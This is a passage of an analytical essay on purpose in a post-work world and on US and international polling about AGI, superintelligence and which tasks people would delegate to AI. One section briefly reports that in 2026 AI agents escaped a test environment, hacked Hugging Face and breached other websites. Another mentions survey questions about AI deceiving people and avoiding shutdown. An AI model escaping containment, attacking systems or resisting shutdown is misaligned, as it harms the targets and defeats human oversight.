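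Two cash-transfer trials have the same limitation, because participants knew that the payments would end and that they would need a job again. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, whether or not they found work. Recipients worked about six days more in a year than the control group. They also rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group, but fewer than a third of them answered the survey, and the happier ones may have been more likely to reply. In a larger American trial, which Altman helped fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that they worked one to two hours a week less than the control group. Their stress fell in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second.

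People seem to suffer most when they lose work against their will, along with money and respect, and to do much better when they stop by choice with enough to live on. This is moderately encouraging for post-work advocates such as Danaher. But everyone in these studies lived in a society that still depended on human work, and even the retired and the rich could see that other people's efforts mattered.

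### Purposes that would survive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). If machines only took over jobs, people could still garden, exercise and raise children. But he imagines technology so advanced that people wouldn't need to put effort into these activities either to get good results. A drug could keep someone fit without exercise, a robot could grow better tomatoes, and an AI might be a more patient parent.

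A world where AI did everything for people would destroy any purpose that comes from achieving something that wouldn't happen otherwise. A nurse who lives for her patients' recovery couldn't regain her purpose by nursing as a hobby, because she would know that her patients would recover just as well without her.

Bostrom thinks much of value would remain. People could enjoy music, beauty and company, which need no further purpose. They could also do things for their own sake, as children do when they play. Boredom needn't be a problem, because the same technology could remove it. But he recognises that people who never felt bored might still lead lives that didn't merit their interest. Many people would think that a man who spent a century contentedly counting blades of grass had wasted his life.

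People could also adopt goals that require their own effort, such as running a marathon or winning the kind of games that Danaher recommends. Bostrom calls such purposes artificial, because people choose them to have something to strive for. Artificial purposes can still matter to people, just as amateur footballers care about the score even though they know that nothing depends on it. But someone who can drop a goal whenever it becomes unpleasant may find it hard to organise her whole life around it.

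Other people can give someone a purpose that is harder to drop. If a woman asks her father to write a speech for her wedding, AI can't do it for him, even if it would write a better one, because she wants his words. Promises, traditions and respect for the dead can create similar reasons to act. Bostrom considers these ties one of the more promising sources of purpose in a world where technology has solved every practical problem.

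Such purposes would last only as long as people wanted these things from one another. If the daughter came to prefer a speech by AI, her father would lose that purpose, just as a human therapist would lose her income if her patients came to prefer AI. Unlike a wage, this purpose doesn't depend on what computing costs. Even if AI could write a better speech for free, the father would still have a reason to write his own if his daughter wanted one from him.

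## What the public says about AGI and superintelligence

Most polls don't show whether people want companies to build AI that might make work unnecessary, because they ask about "AI" and few people take that to mean AGI. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Pollsters who want opinions about AGI therefore have to describe it first.

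### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute had the polling firm Bryson Gillette survey 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The survey described two kinds of system (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). "Expert-level AI", which is close to AGI, pursues complex goals on its own and performs as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks. The survey's examples included running an entire research project, treating patients as well as a specialist and carrying out a business plan over several years. "Superhuman AI", or superintelligence, would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". For example, it could outmanoeuvre human organisations and design even better AI.

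Respondents rated possible benefits as good or bad reasons to develop each kind of AI. These are the shares who called each benefit a good reason:

| Expert-level AI | Good reason | Superhuman AI | Good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases | 83% | Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% |
| Education and healthcare regardless of location or income | 75% | Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66% |
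| Faster economic growth | 70% | Competing with other countries | 59% |
| Addressing climate change | 66% | Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% |
| Eliminating dangerous jobs | 65% | Exploring and colonising space | 56% |
| Competing with other countries | 60% | Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% |
| New institutions for cooperation | 57% | | |

They also rated possible risks as reasons not to develop it:

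| Expert-level AI | Good reason not to | Superhuman AI | Good reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways | 64% | Systems becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| Massive concentration of wealth and power | 63% | Potential human extinction | 66% |
| AI systems coordinating without people | 63% | Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65% |
| Military surveillance and automated weapons | 61% | Replacing human decision-making | 65% |
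| Mass unemployment | 61% | Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Systems improving without human permission | 59% | Transforming human society and values | 61% |

Five of the seven benefits of expert-level AI persuaded more people than any of its risks did, but for superhuman AI, only one benefit did. Part of the difference may come from which benefits were listed for each. "Curing diseases" persuaded 83% of people, but "ending disease, aging, and death" persuaded only 58%, perhaps because many people want diseases cured but don't want to abolish death.

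Although they liked the benefits, most people didn't want companies to develop such AI under current conditions. For expert-level AI, 17% said nobody should ever develop it, and 40% said developers should wait until they could show it was safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 30% said never, and about 34% wanted proof first. Bryson Gillette calls both groups "not bought in". It calls people "bought in" if they wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and "ambiguous" if they fell in between.

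Bryson Gillette's report gives two figures for the share of people who were bought in to expert-level AI. The share is just under one in ten in the summary, but 17% in the profiles of respondents and the table of results. The table also gives the share among people who knew a lot (18%), a moderate amount (16%) or little (21%) about AI. Weighting these by the size of each group gives 17%, so the summary is almost certainly wrong. "Just under one in ten" may be a slip for "just under one in five".

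The same table contains another likely error. It lists 71% of people who knew a lot about AI as not bought in to expert-level AI, 20% as ambiguous and 18% as bought in, which adds up to 109%. If the first figure were 61%, the three would add up to 99% and match the overall result.

The sponsor had a clear interest in the answers. It published them on 19 October 2025, three days before it launched the Statement on Superintelligence, and the survey's demand for proof of safety closely resembles the statement's first condition. The survey was balanced in some respects, mentioning enormous benefits as well as extreme risks. But it also stated that many researchers expect superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, without mentioning researchers who expect a slower transition.

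The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also makes support look smaller than it was. It stresses that only 5% of adults back "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but that figure counts only those who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Another 12% or so wanted expert-level AI to go through normal business processes, which arguably describes the status quo better.

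People who scored well on a test of what AI can already do were more worried. For example, 79% of them called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. The institute takes this as a sign that knowledge leads people to demand tighter safeguards. But some of the test questions asked whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who reads about AI's dangers would do well on those, so the test may partly measure worry. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced, or who used AI every day, were more open to unrestricted development.

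Many respondents expected AI to develop in a way they didn't want. Three quarters thought someone would develop expert-level AI, and 49% expected it within two years. About half thought developers would build it quickly with minimal safeguards.

Bryson Gillette asked again in late September 2026, this time polling 1,000 registered voters. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. The lower figure than 2025's 64% doesn't show that opposition fell, because the questions differed. The 2025 question included an answer for people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe, while the 2026 question made them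 choose between support and opposition.

### The Anthropic Public Record

The Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), a much larger survey, covers hopes and fears about AI in general. YouGov conducted it online in November and December 2025, questioning 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over.

Respondents chose their top three hopes from a list of 17. Nearly half (48%) chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, and 36% chose helping people with disabilities. Technological progress and making life easier tied at 23%. The least popular hopes were for uses where AI might replace human contact, such as therapy and reducing loneliness.

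Of 20 possible harms, people worried most about job loss (64%), people becoming too dependent on AI to think for themselves (56%), and misinformation (52%). Anthropic's percentages include anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". People worried more about criminals and governments misusing AI than about AI "going rogue".

Job loss was the most common fear in both parties and in every state, ranging from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more likely to worry about it than people who had at most finished high school, which is consistent with AI now being best at the kind of work highly educated people do. But people who used AI every day at work were less likely to worry (54%) than people who never used it (70%). Daily users may have learned how much of their job AI can't do, or AI may help most with the jobs they have.

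**Cognitive dependency.** Worry about dependency also fell with use, from 62% of people who never used AI at work to 46% of those who used it daily. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly about the future.

That is a reasonable reading of what people feel, but it is little evidence of whether AI has weakened anyone's thinking. Losing email would disrupt an office even if nobody there had become worse at thinking. A student who had stopped learning might feel no disruption until her exam, and the students in the Turkish experiment overestimated how much they had learned. People who fear dependency may also avoid AI for that reason, so they would have little to miss if it were gone. Teachers, who see other people's work,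 were among the most worried, second only to people in arts and design.

**AI at work.** Anthropic also asked people how well AI could do each of 14 workplace tasks today and how much AI they would want for it in their own job. Three quarters thought AI was at least as good as people at research, the highest share for any task. The lowest was 44%, for service and support. For most tasks, a majority wanted no AI involvement. Even for research and data analysis, which people rated among AI's strengths, nearly half wanted none.

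The better people thought AI was at a task, the more willing they were to have it involved, as one would expect if their objections were about how well it performs. But performance can't explain everything. If 75% think AI is at least as good as people at research and nearly half want no AI in their own research, at least a fifth must hold both views. Some of them may object on principle, others may fear for their jobs, and others, such as a bus driver, may have answered "none" because they don't do any research.

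Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution. 20% trusted the federal government, 20% trusted international bodies, and 43% trusted independent experts. Yet 71% of respondents, and 68% of Republicans, wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. When people chose three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, 47% picked making AI companies legally liable for harm and 44% picked putting safety before growth.

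Anthropic sells AI and tries to influence its regulation. It presents the results alongside its own proposals for mandatory safety testing and government power to block dangerous systems, and the public's answers appear to support those proposals. Still, a company that wanted only flattering results would probably have left out the 15%. The main limitation for judging the AGI project is that Anthropic didn't describe AGI, so someone who hopes that AI will cure Alzheimer's may be thinking of a program that designs drugs rather than AGI.

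### Polls after the summer of 2026

The autumn polls followed several alarming months. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that AI agents had recently breached websites of companies, research institutions and government agencies. Leaders of AI companies then called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. In late September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 29 September President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord.

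YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News on 16–18 September, before the accord. Most worried that AI models would harm people by acting on their own, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. But very few wanted to stop AI completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most thought the United States had to develop AI to compete, and to do so faster than China. Most also expected medical and scientific breakthroughs, and most wanted development to slow down.

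AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed people on 24–28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and as many said the same about protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

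Two days later, Quinnipiac University released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll in which 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% said companies should slow down. 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents doing so.

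How many people fear extinction depends heavily on the question. The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were only somewhat concerned. When an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post on 9–13 October asked how high the risk was, 33% said it was high, which is close to Quinnipiac's 38%. About a third of Americans therefore seem to take the danger very seriously, and many more seem to think it is possible.

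The Ipsos poll also found that 57% considered AI bad for society, but 50% considered it good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These views are compatible, since an accountant may save an hour a day with AI and still think it will put her younger colleagues out of work. In the same poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it.

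Young people were especially negative. Among those under 30, 65% called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. A year earlier, supporters of expert-level AI in Bryson Gillette's survey tended to be young, but they were also mostly men and often worked in technology, so they may not have been typical of their generation. Still, young people's opinions may really have changed, since Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes cooled during 2026, especially among young adults.

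### How opinion has changed

Most of the change in the public's mood by autumn 2026 came before that summer's incidents. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes about AI* (2026) reports answers to a nearly identical question since 2021. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share was 52% in both August 2023 and June 2026. But the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over twenty years grew from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

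People also gave similar answers about the pace of AI before and after the incidents. In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In a YouGov poll for The Economist that spring, 71% thought so, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*.

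A July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI, had similar results. Of the 1,001 people polled, 72% preferred slowing AI down, 8% preferred speeding it up, and 86% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

| Poll | When | Faster, or already too slow | Slower, or already too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
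| AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | 8% | 72% |
| Pew | February 2026 | 2% | 63% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 8% | 64% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | – | 77%, including 30% who would stop for now |

The questions are worded too differently for these figures to show a small trend. Pew, for instance, let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. But a large change in opinion after July 2026 should have been visible, and Quinnipiac, which repeated its own question, found hardly any change. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The share was 44% in a Quinnipiac poll in April 2025, so opinion seems to have worsened before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

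The best early survey about AGI is the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). In June 2018, before ChatGPT was released, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. They found that 31% supported developing it and 27% opposed it. More people expected it to be harmful (34%) than beneficial (26%), and 12% thought the outcome could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction.

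Opposition has probably grown since then. The 58% who opposed superintelligence in 2026 were asked about a much more powerful system, which explains some of the difference from 27%. But Pew asked nearly the same question each time and also found a large increase in concern.

A 2017 survey by the Future of Life Institute can't be used as a starting point because it mainly reached people already interested in superintelligence. The institute put the questionnaire online to accompany *Life 3.0*, a book by its co-founder Max Tegmark, and let anyone answer. One question was whether they wanted superintelligence.

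### Why people want cures and delay

Americans seem to want AI to cure diseases and stay under human control, and its development to slow down but not stop. A person can want all of these at once. A woman whose husband has Parkinson's disease might hope that AI will find a treatment but distrust the companies that build it. She might want someone else to test their systems first, as she would want for a new drug. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, about three quarters of respondents supported regulating advanced AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before anyone uses it.

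Much of the remaining conflict between polls comes from pollsters asking about different things. CBS asked about AI as a whole, which includes chatbots that help with emails and software that reads medical scans. Few people would ban all of that. The 30% who never want superhuman AI were thinking of something far more powerful. The 30% in Quinnipiac's poll who favored stopping development would stop only powerful systems, and only until someone could evaluate them.

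Polls can't settle whether the woman has to give anything up. She can have both the treatment and a ban on superintelligence if Aguirre is right about tool AI, but if Gwern is right, she might get control and have to wait longer for the treatment.

Pollsters rarely ask people what trade-offs they would accept. Quinnipiac came closest when it asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% agreed. But slower development is an abstract drawback, and fewer people might have agreed if the question had said that a treatment for Parkinson's would arrive three years later. That wording would also be a fairer test of Mechanize's argument against delay.

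Some answers are inconsistent because surveys often let people approve of each policy separately. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 52% of people who work on AI supported unrestricted development, but even more supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least a few must have supported both. Questions that make people choose between policies avoid this. When Anthropic asked for the three best ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity, 27% chose slowing it down, far fewer than chose legal liability. This suggests that many people would accept slowing AI down but want other remedies more.

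Wording can also raise measured support for caution. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach", which would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. Because that option also promised to keep dangerous tools from terrorists, the result doesn't show how much speed voters would give up for ordinary safety tests. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, concluded that people reject both stopping AI and leaving the industry alone. The CBS poll, whose sponsor doesn't campaign for caution, found much the same two years later.

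People can accept competition with China as a reason to develop AI quickly and still want to slow down. Most people told CBS that the United States must develop AI faster than China, but fewer than half told AP-NORC that competing with China was highly important. Voters may care more about their jobs and about keeping AI under control than about staying ahead.

People want humans to control AI, but most don't trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in these leaders, and people feared human misuse more than autonomous agents. An AI that obeyed its company perfectly might not reassure them much, even though it would be under human control. People also want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it will do a good job. In the Ipsos poll, two thirds said the federal government wasn't doing enough, but 49% trusted neither party to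 handle AI. That may be why independent experts ranked so far ahead of both companies and governments in Anthropic's survey.

### Other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, cited in Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index Report*, 39% of American respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Agreement was highest in China (83%), Indonesia (80%) and Thailand (77%), while in the Netherlands it was 36%. Since 2022, agreement had risen in several of the more sceptical countries, by ten percentage points in Germany and France but only four in the United States.

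Ipsos interviews people online, and its respondents in countries such as China, Indonesia and Thailand are more urban, educated and well-off than the general population. This may explain some of the gap with America. People in China may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. But the contrast also appears in South Korea, a rich democracy where nearly everyone is online. A 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries found that 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% of Americans.

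Trust in government may explain some of the optimism, but not in Japan. In a study that the accounting firm KPMG published in 2023, 86% of people in China, 70% in India and 60% in Singapore were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain, according to Axios. In Japan only 47% were confident, yet just 23% told Ipsos in 2023 that AI products made them nervous, far fewer than in the United States. Asian publics therefore seem to have different reasons for worrying less. Workers in fast-growing economies may expect AI to bring them better jobs, while an ageing country such as Japan may need machines to make up for a shortage of workers.

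People can be optimistic about AI and still want it regulated. Across the 17 countries in KPMG's study, 71% of respondents thought regulation was necessary. The surveys in the *AI Index Report* also cover products people can already buy, so they are weak evidence of what people think about AGI. Someone who likes a translation app may not want a machine that could do their job, or one that no government could control.

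## Which tasks people would hand over

People may be glad to let an AI book their flights even if they oppose superintelligence, or refuse to let it write their novels even if they like AI. Researchers therefore have to ask about particular jobs and tasks to find out what people would hand over. Shao and colleagues asked workers about their own tasks. Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, asked the public about whole occupations, and Wheeler and colleagues asked AI users about everyday life.

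### Workers on their own tasks

The 1,500 American workers surveyed by Shao and colleagues rated tasks they had done in their own occupation. They first considered how much they enjoyed each task and how worried they would be about losing their job if AI did it. Then they rated how much they would want AI to do the task if it could do the whole thing, from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("entirely").

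The researchers averaged the answers for each of 844 tasks. For 46.1% of tasks the average was above 3, which they call a positive attitude to automation. Few tasks were clearly wanted or unwanted, though. About 7% averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less. These are some of the tasks at each end:

| Workers most wanted AI to do | Average | Workers least wanted AI to do | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
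| Schedule appointments with clients (tax preparers) | 5.00 | Trace lost baggage (ticket agents) | 1.50 |
| Keep files on emergency calls (emergency dispatchers) | 4.67 | Ask suppliers what they have in stock (logistics analysts) | 1.50 |
| Correct past errors in pay (payroll clerks) | 4.60 | Write articles and newsletters (editors) | 1.60 |
| Keep a database of customers (online merchants) | 4.50 | Catalogue books and films (librarians) | 1.67 |
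| Report statistical results (statisticians) | 4.50 | Prepare or examine accounts (accountants) | 1.75 |
| Approve and adjust budgets (computer scientists) | 4.17 | Create designs and layouts (graphic designers) | 1.78 |

Most of the tasks on the left are record-keeping, but those on the right are harder to explain. Many people would expect editors to want to keep writing, but tracing a suitcase sounds like a chore. Perhaps ticket agents like helping an upset traveller, or too few of them answered to give a reliable average. The researchers collected 7,016 ratings before excluding any, which is at most about eight per task on average, and a score of 4.67 could come from three people.

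Workers who rated the same task also disagreed a lot. After the researchers allowed for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings. The share rose to about 40% in a subset of 238 tasks with a stronger signal, but the researchers had picked those tasks partly because workers agreed about them, so the share was bound to rise. The survey is therefore better evidence that workers in general have mixed feelings about automation than that librarians in particular want to keep cataloguing.

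Workers who wanted at least moderate automation of a task could choose their reasons from a list. In 69% of these cases they said it would free their time for higher-value work, and in 47% they said the task was repetitive or tedious. Workers would move to higher-value work only if their employers had such work to offer and didn't use the saved hours to cut their jobs.

Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, or tasks whose automation might put their jobs at risk, but both correlations were fairly weak (−0.28 and −0.22, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Resistance was strongest in arts, design and media, where only 17.1% of tasks had an average rating above 3. One worker there wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but specified "No content creation."

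*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) concludes that tasks workers associate with agency or happiness may be more exposed to AI. The researchers surveyed people about 171 tasks and used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131, so more than 98% of the ratings came from a model. More workers would need to be surveyed to establish how most of them feel about these tasks.

Shao and colleagues also checked whether start-ups were building what workers want. They matched AI companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator to the tasks in their survey, and 41% of the matches involved tasks workers had little desire to automate. The researchers call this a critical mismatch, but they classified about 44% of all tasks that way, so companies that picked tasks at random would have done slightly worse. The start-ups seem to have been indifferent to workers' wishes rather than opposed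 to them.

### What a task needs and what a worker wants

The survey's best-known result, that workers want an equal partnership with AI, comes from a question about how much collaboration a task needs, not how much a worker wants. H3 (equal partnership), the middle level of the Human Agency Scale, was the most common level in 47 of 104 occupations (45.2%). A payroll clerk who wants to be rid of a task might still choose H3 because she expects the AI to make mistakes unless she checks its work.

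The questions just before it also asked about the task's requirements, such as how much physical labour, uncertainty, expertise and empathy it involved. But workers who chose H3 or higher could then say why, and one listed reason was that the task involved important decisions they would like to control. So the answers probably mix what workers think a task needs with what they want for themselves, and nobody can separate the two.

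Shao and colleagues asked 52 AI experts the same question about the same tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for about a quarter. The researchers conclude that workers generally prefer more human agency than the technology requires, and expect friction as AI improves.

But if both groups were judging what the task needs, part of the gap between them is a disagreement about facts. A court clerk may know that many forms arrive with a page missing, while an AI researcher may know that the latest models can cope with missing pages. Either could be right about the task as a whole. The experts build AI and mostly don't do these jobs, and they agreed with one another only moderately (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

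The experts' answers also soon became outdated. In early 2025 they thought that only two occupations, mathematicians and aerospace engineers, consisted mainly of tasks needing continuous human involvement. By October 2026 an OpenAI model was solving whole research problems in mathematics. In the workers' ratings, editors were the only occupation made up mainly of such tasks. Better AI may change that answer if it reflects what editors think a task needs, but may not if it reflects how they want to spend their working day.

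### When AI is better and cheaper

One way to separate the two is to tell people to assume that the AI does the job well. Friis and Riley did this for 940 occupations. Their 2,357 respondents rated about ten occupations each, which gave roughly 25 ratings per occupation. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* explains that respondents rated each occupation twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining AI that outperformed people at lower cost.

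The public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with better and cheaper AI. Friis and Riley infer that, for most occupations, people object to AI's performance and will object less as it improves. Only 12% of occupations remained off-limits because people found automating them morally repugnant.

The figures justify a weaker conclusion. At first, 70% of occupations lacked support for automation. With better AI, 42% still lacked it, which is 60% of the original group and includes many occupations that people didn't consider off-limits. If that 42% includes all the off-limits occupations, people neither supported nor ruled out automating about 30% of all occupations.

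Even when people were told to imagine AI that did the job better than humans, too few supported handing over some occupations, including nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026). Their reasons may have differed by occupation. Some may not have believed that AI could run a reactor better than people do, so their objection would still be about performance. Others may like buying bread from a person they know, or think that too many people would lose their jobs. Support could also have grown a lot in an occupation without reaching the level that counted as support, so a count of occupations can hide part of the change.

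The design may also have exaggerated the effect of better AI. The same people answered after reading each description, so they could see that the second was meant to make a difference, and some may have raised their answers for that reason. Showing each person only one description would avoid this problem.

Still, the survey of workers also suggests that performance is the most common worry. When Shao and colleagues asked workers an open question about how they imagined using AI, 28% voiced fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% didn't trust AI to be accurate or reliable, 23% feared for their jobs, and 16% said that AI lacked human qualities. So of all the workers, about one in eight raised reliability unprompted and about one in twenty raised human qualities. More would probably have mentioned human qualities if asked directly.

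People object much less to AI that helps someone do a job. SUFE Academic Newsletter reports that 94% of respondents favoured using current AI to augment human work, and nearly 96% favoured using a more advanced version. These figures may be shares of occupations rather than respondents, like the study's other main results. Either way, the question is easy to agree with, because it doesn't mention that such AI can also lead to people losing their jobs.

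### Occupations people would keep human

The 12% that remained off-limits amounts to about 113 occupations. Friis and Riley measured moral repugnance, the view that using AI in a role is wrong whatever the benefits, on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored highest (5.91), followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), administrative law judges (5.62) and athletes (5.52). SUFE Academic Newsletter also lists funeral directors and artists. File clerks scored lowest (2.17), and search marketing strategists, transportation planners, switchboard operators and biostatisticians scored only slightly higher.

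Athletes are the easiest case to explain, because spectators want to see what a person can do. With clergy, therapists and childcare workers, the relationship may be valuable partly because a person is in it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about three quarters of Americans similarly said that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. About as many said that it should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather.

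The judges are more surprising, because administrative law judges settle disputes with government agencies, such as whether someone qualifies for a disability benefit, and don't sentence criminals. Much of the philosophical case for a human judge depends on blame, and nobody is blamed in a benefits hearing. The public seems to want human judges in more cases than that argument covers, perhaps because a person who could lose her income wants someone to hear her side.

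*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) helps to explain such reactions. Americans judged a wide range of uses of AI, and five qualities predicted most of the differences in how acceptable they found them: how risky, beneficial, dishonest and unnatural a use seemed, and how much it seemed to reduce accountability. A car with no human on board stood out as risky. Spiritual guidance from AI seemed, above all, unnatural. Hiring people or grading students without human review seemed to reduce accountability.

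The objection that driverless cars are risky is about performance, because better AI would make them less risky. Better AI would do little to make an AI priest seem natural, although people may get used to things that once seemed unnatural. Objections about accountability don't fit well under either performance or principle. A school that uses AI to grade could restore accountability by making a teacher answer for every grade, even if the AI didn't improve. So some objections that seem to be about principle may be about how an institution uses AI, and the institution could meet them by changing its rules.

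These five qualities predict people's judgements but may not cause them. Someone who hates the idea of a robot looking after her elderly mother may call it risky and unnatural because she hates it. If so, evidence that the robot was safe might not change her mind.

Following the public's wishes would also protect some workers, such as therapists, much more than others, such as file clerks. Friis and Riley found that the occupations people resisted automating tend to pay more, though childcare is an exception, and employ a disproportionate share of white workers and women. They warn that this resistance could increase economic and racial inequality while reducing gender inequality.

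An occupation also consists of many tasks, and people may feel differently about each. Parents who are appalled by the idea of an AI nursery might not mind AI keeping the attendance register. Emergency dispatchers were among the most eager to hand over their filing, but that is not evidence of whether they or their callers want AI to answer the phone.

### Everyday life

Most tasks people could delegate to an AI agent are not part of anyone's job. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues, conducted from April to July 2026, covered nine areas of life. In each area, each respondent saw one of five tasks at random and said how much of it they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The scale went from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"), with 2 meaning "a moderate amount".

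| Area of life | Average share people wanted AI to do (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household management | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Apart from mental health, the areas scored fairly close together. People wanted AI to do only slightly less of their creative projects than of their travel planning, a difference of less than half a point. For mental health and emotional support, 32% wanted no AI at all, which matches the public's resistance to AI therapists.

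Averages can also hide disagreement. Personal finance had one of the highest shares of people who wanted AI to do everything (17%) and the second-highest share who wanted it to do nothing (19%). Some people may see managing their money as a chore they'd like to be rid of, while others may worry that an agent could empty their account.

Trust in the AI was by far the strongest predictor of how much of a task people wanted it to do. In the researchers' model, someone who trusted the agent completely would want about 1.9 points more automation than someone who didn't trust it at all, if their other answers were the same. Someone extremely worried that automation would make life less fulfilling would want about 0.3 points less than someone with no such worry. Expecting to save money raised the amount people wanted by about as much. People also wanted more automation of tasks for which they had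 already used AI.

This fits the view that most objections are about performance, but people's willingness to delegate could also affect how much trust they report. A man who finds an AI counsellor repellent may say he doesn't trust it, even though no safety record would persuade him to use one. Similarly, people may have tried AI on certain tasks because they were already happy to hand them over.

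Privacy worries didn't predict how much people wanted to delegate once the researchers controlled for trust and the other factors. These worries were strongest in mental health and finance, so they may still matter. Someone who fears that an agent will sell their bank records has a reason not to trust it, and their reluctance would appear in the statistical model as a lack of trust.

People trusted a human worker (3.41 out of 5) and a team of a person and an AI (3.43) about equally, and an AI alone less (3.02). Most would not pay much for automation. Half of the answers about its value were $5 a month or less, and about 30% were zero. For mental health and emotional support, 44% would pay nothing even for a single use.

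These respondents were unusually comfortable with AI. All of them had used it, 54% used a language model at least once a day, and 62% had a positive attitude towards AI. The researchers recruited some through their own networks and the rest from an online survey platform. About half of all Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, so a typical group of Americans would probably want to hand over less in most areas. The ranking of the areas may apply more widely, since even this group was wary of AI in mental health.

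### Keeping the final say

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work but leaves the important decisions to them. One respondent wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wanted an agent to cancel a subscription without fuss, as long as it showed proof.

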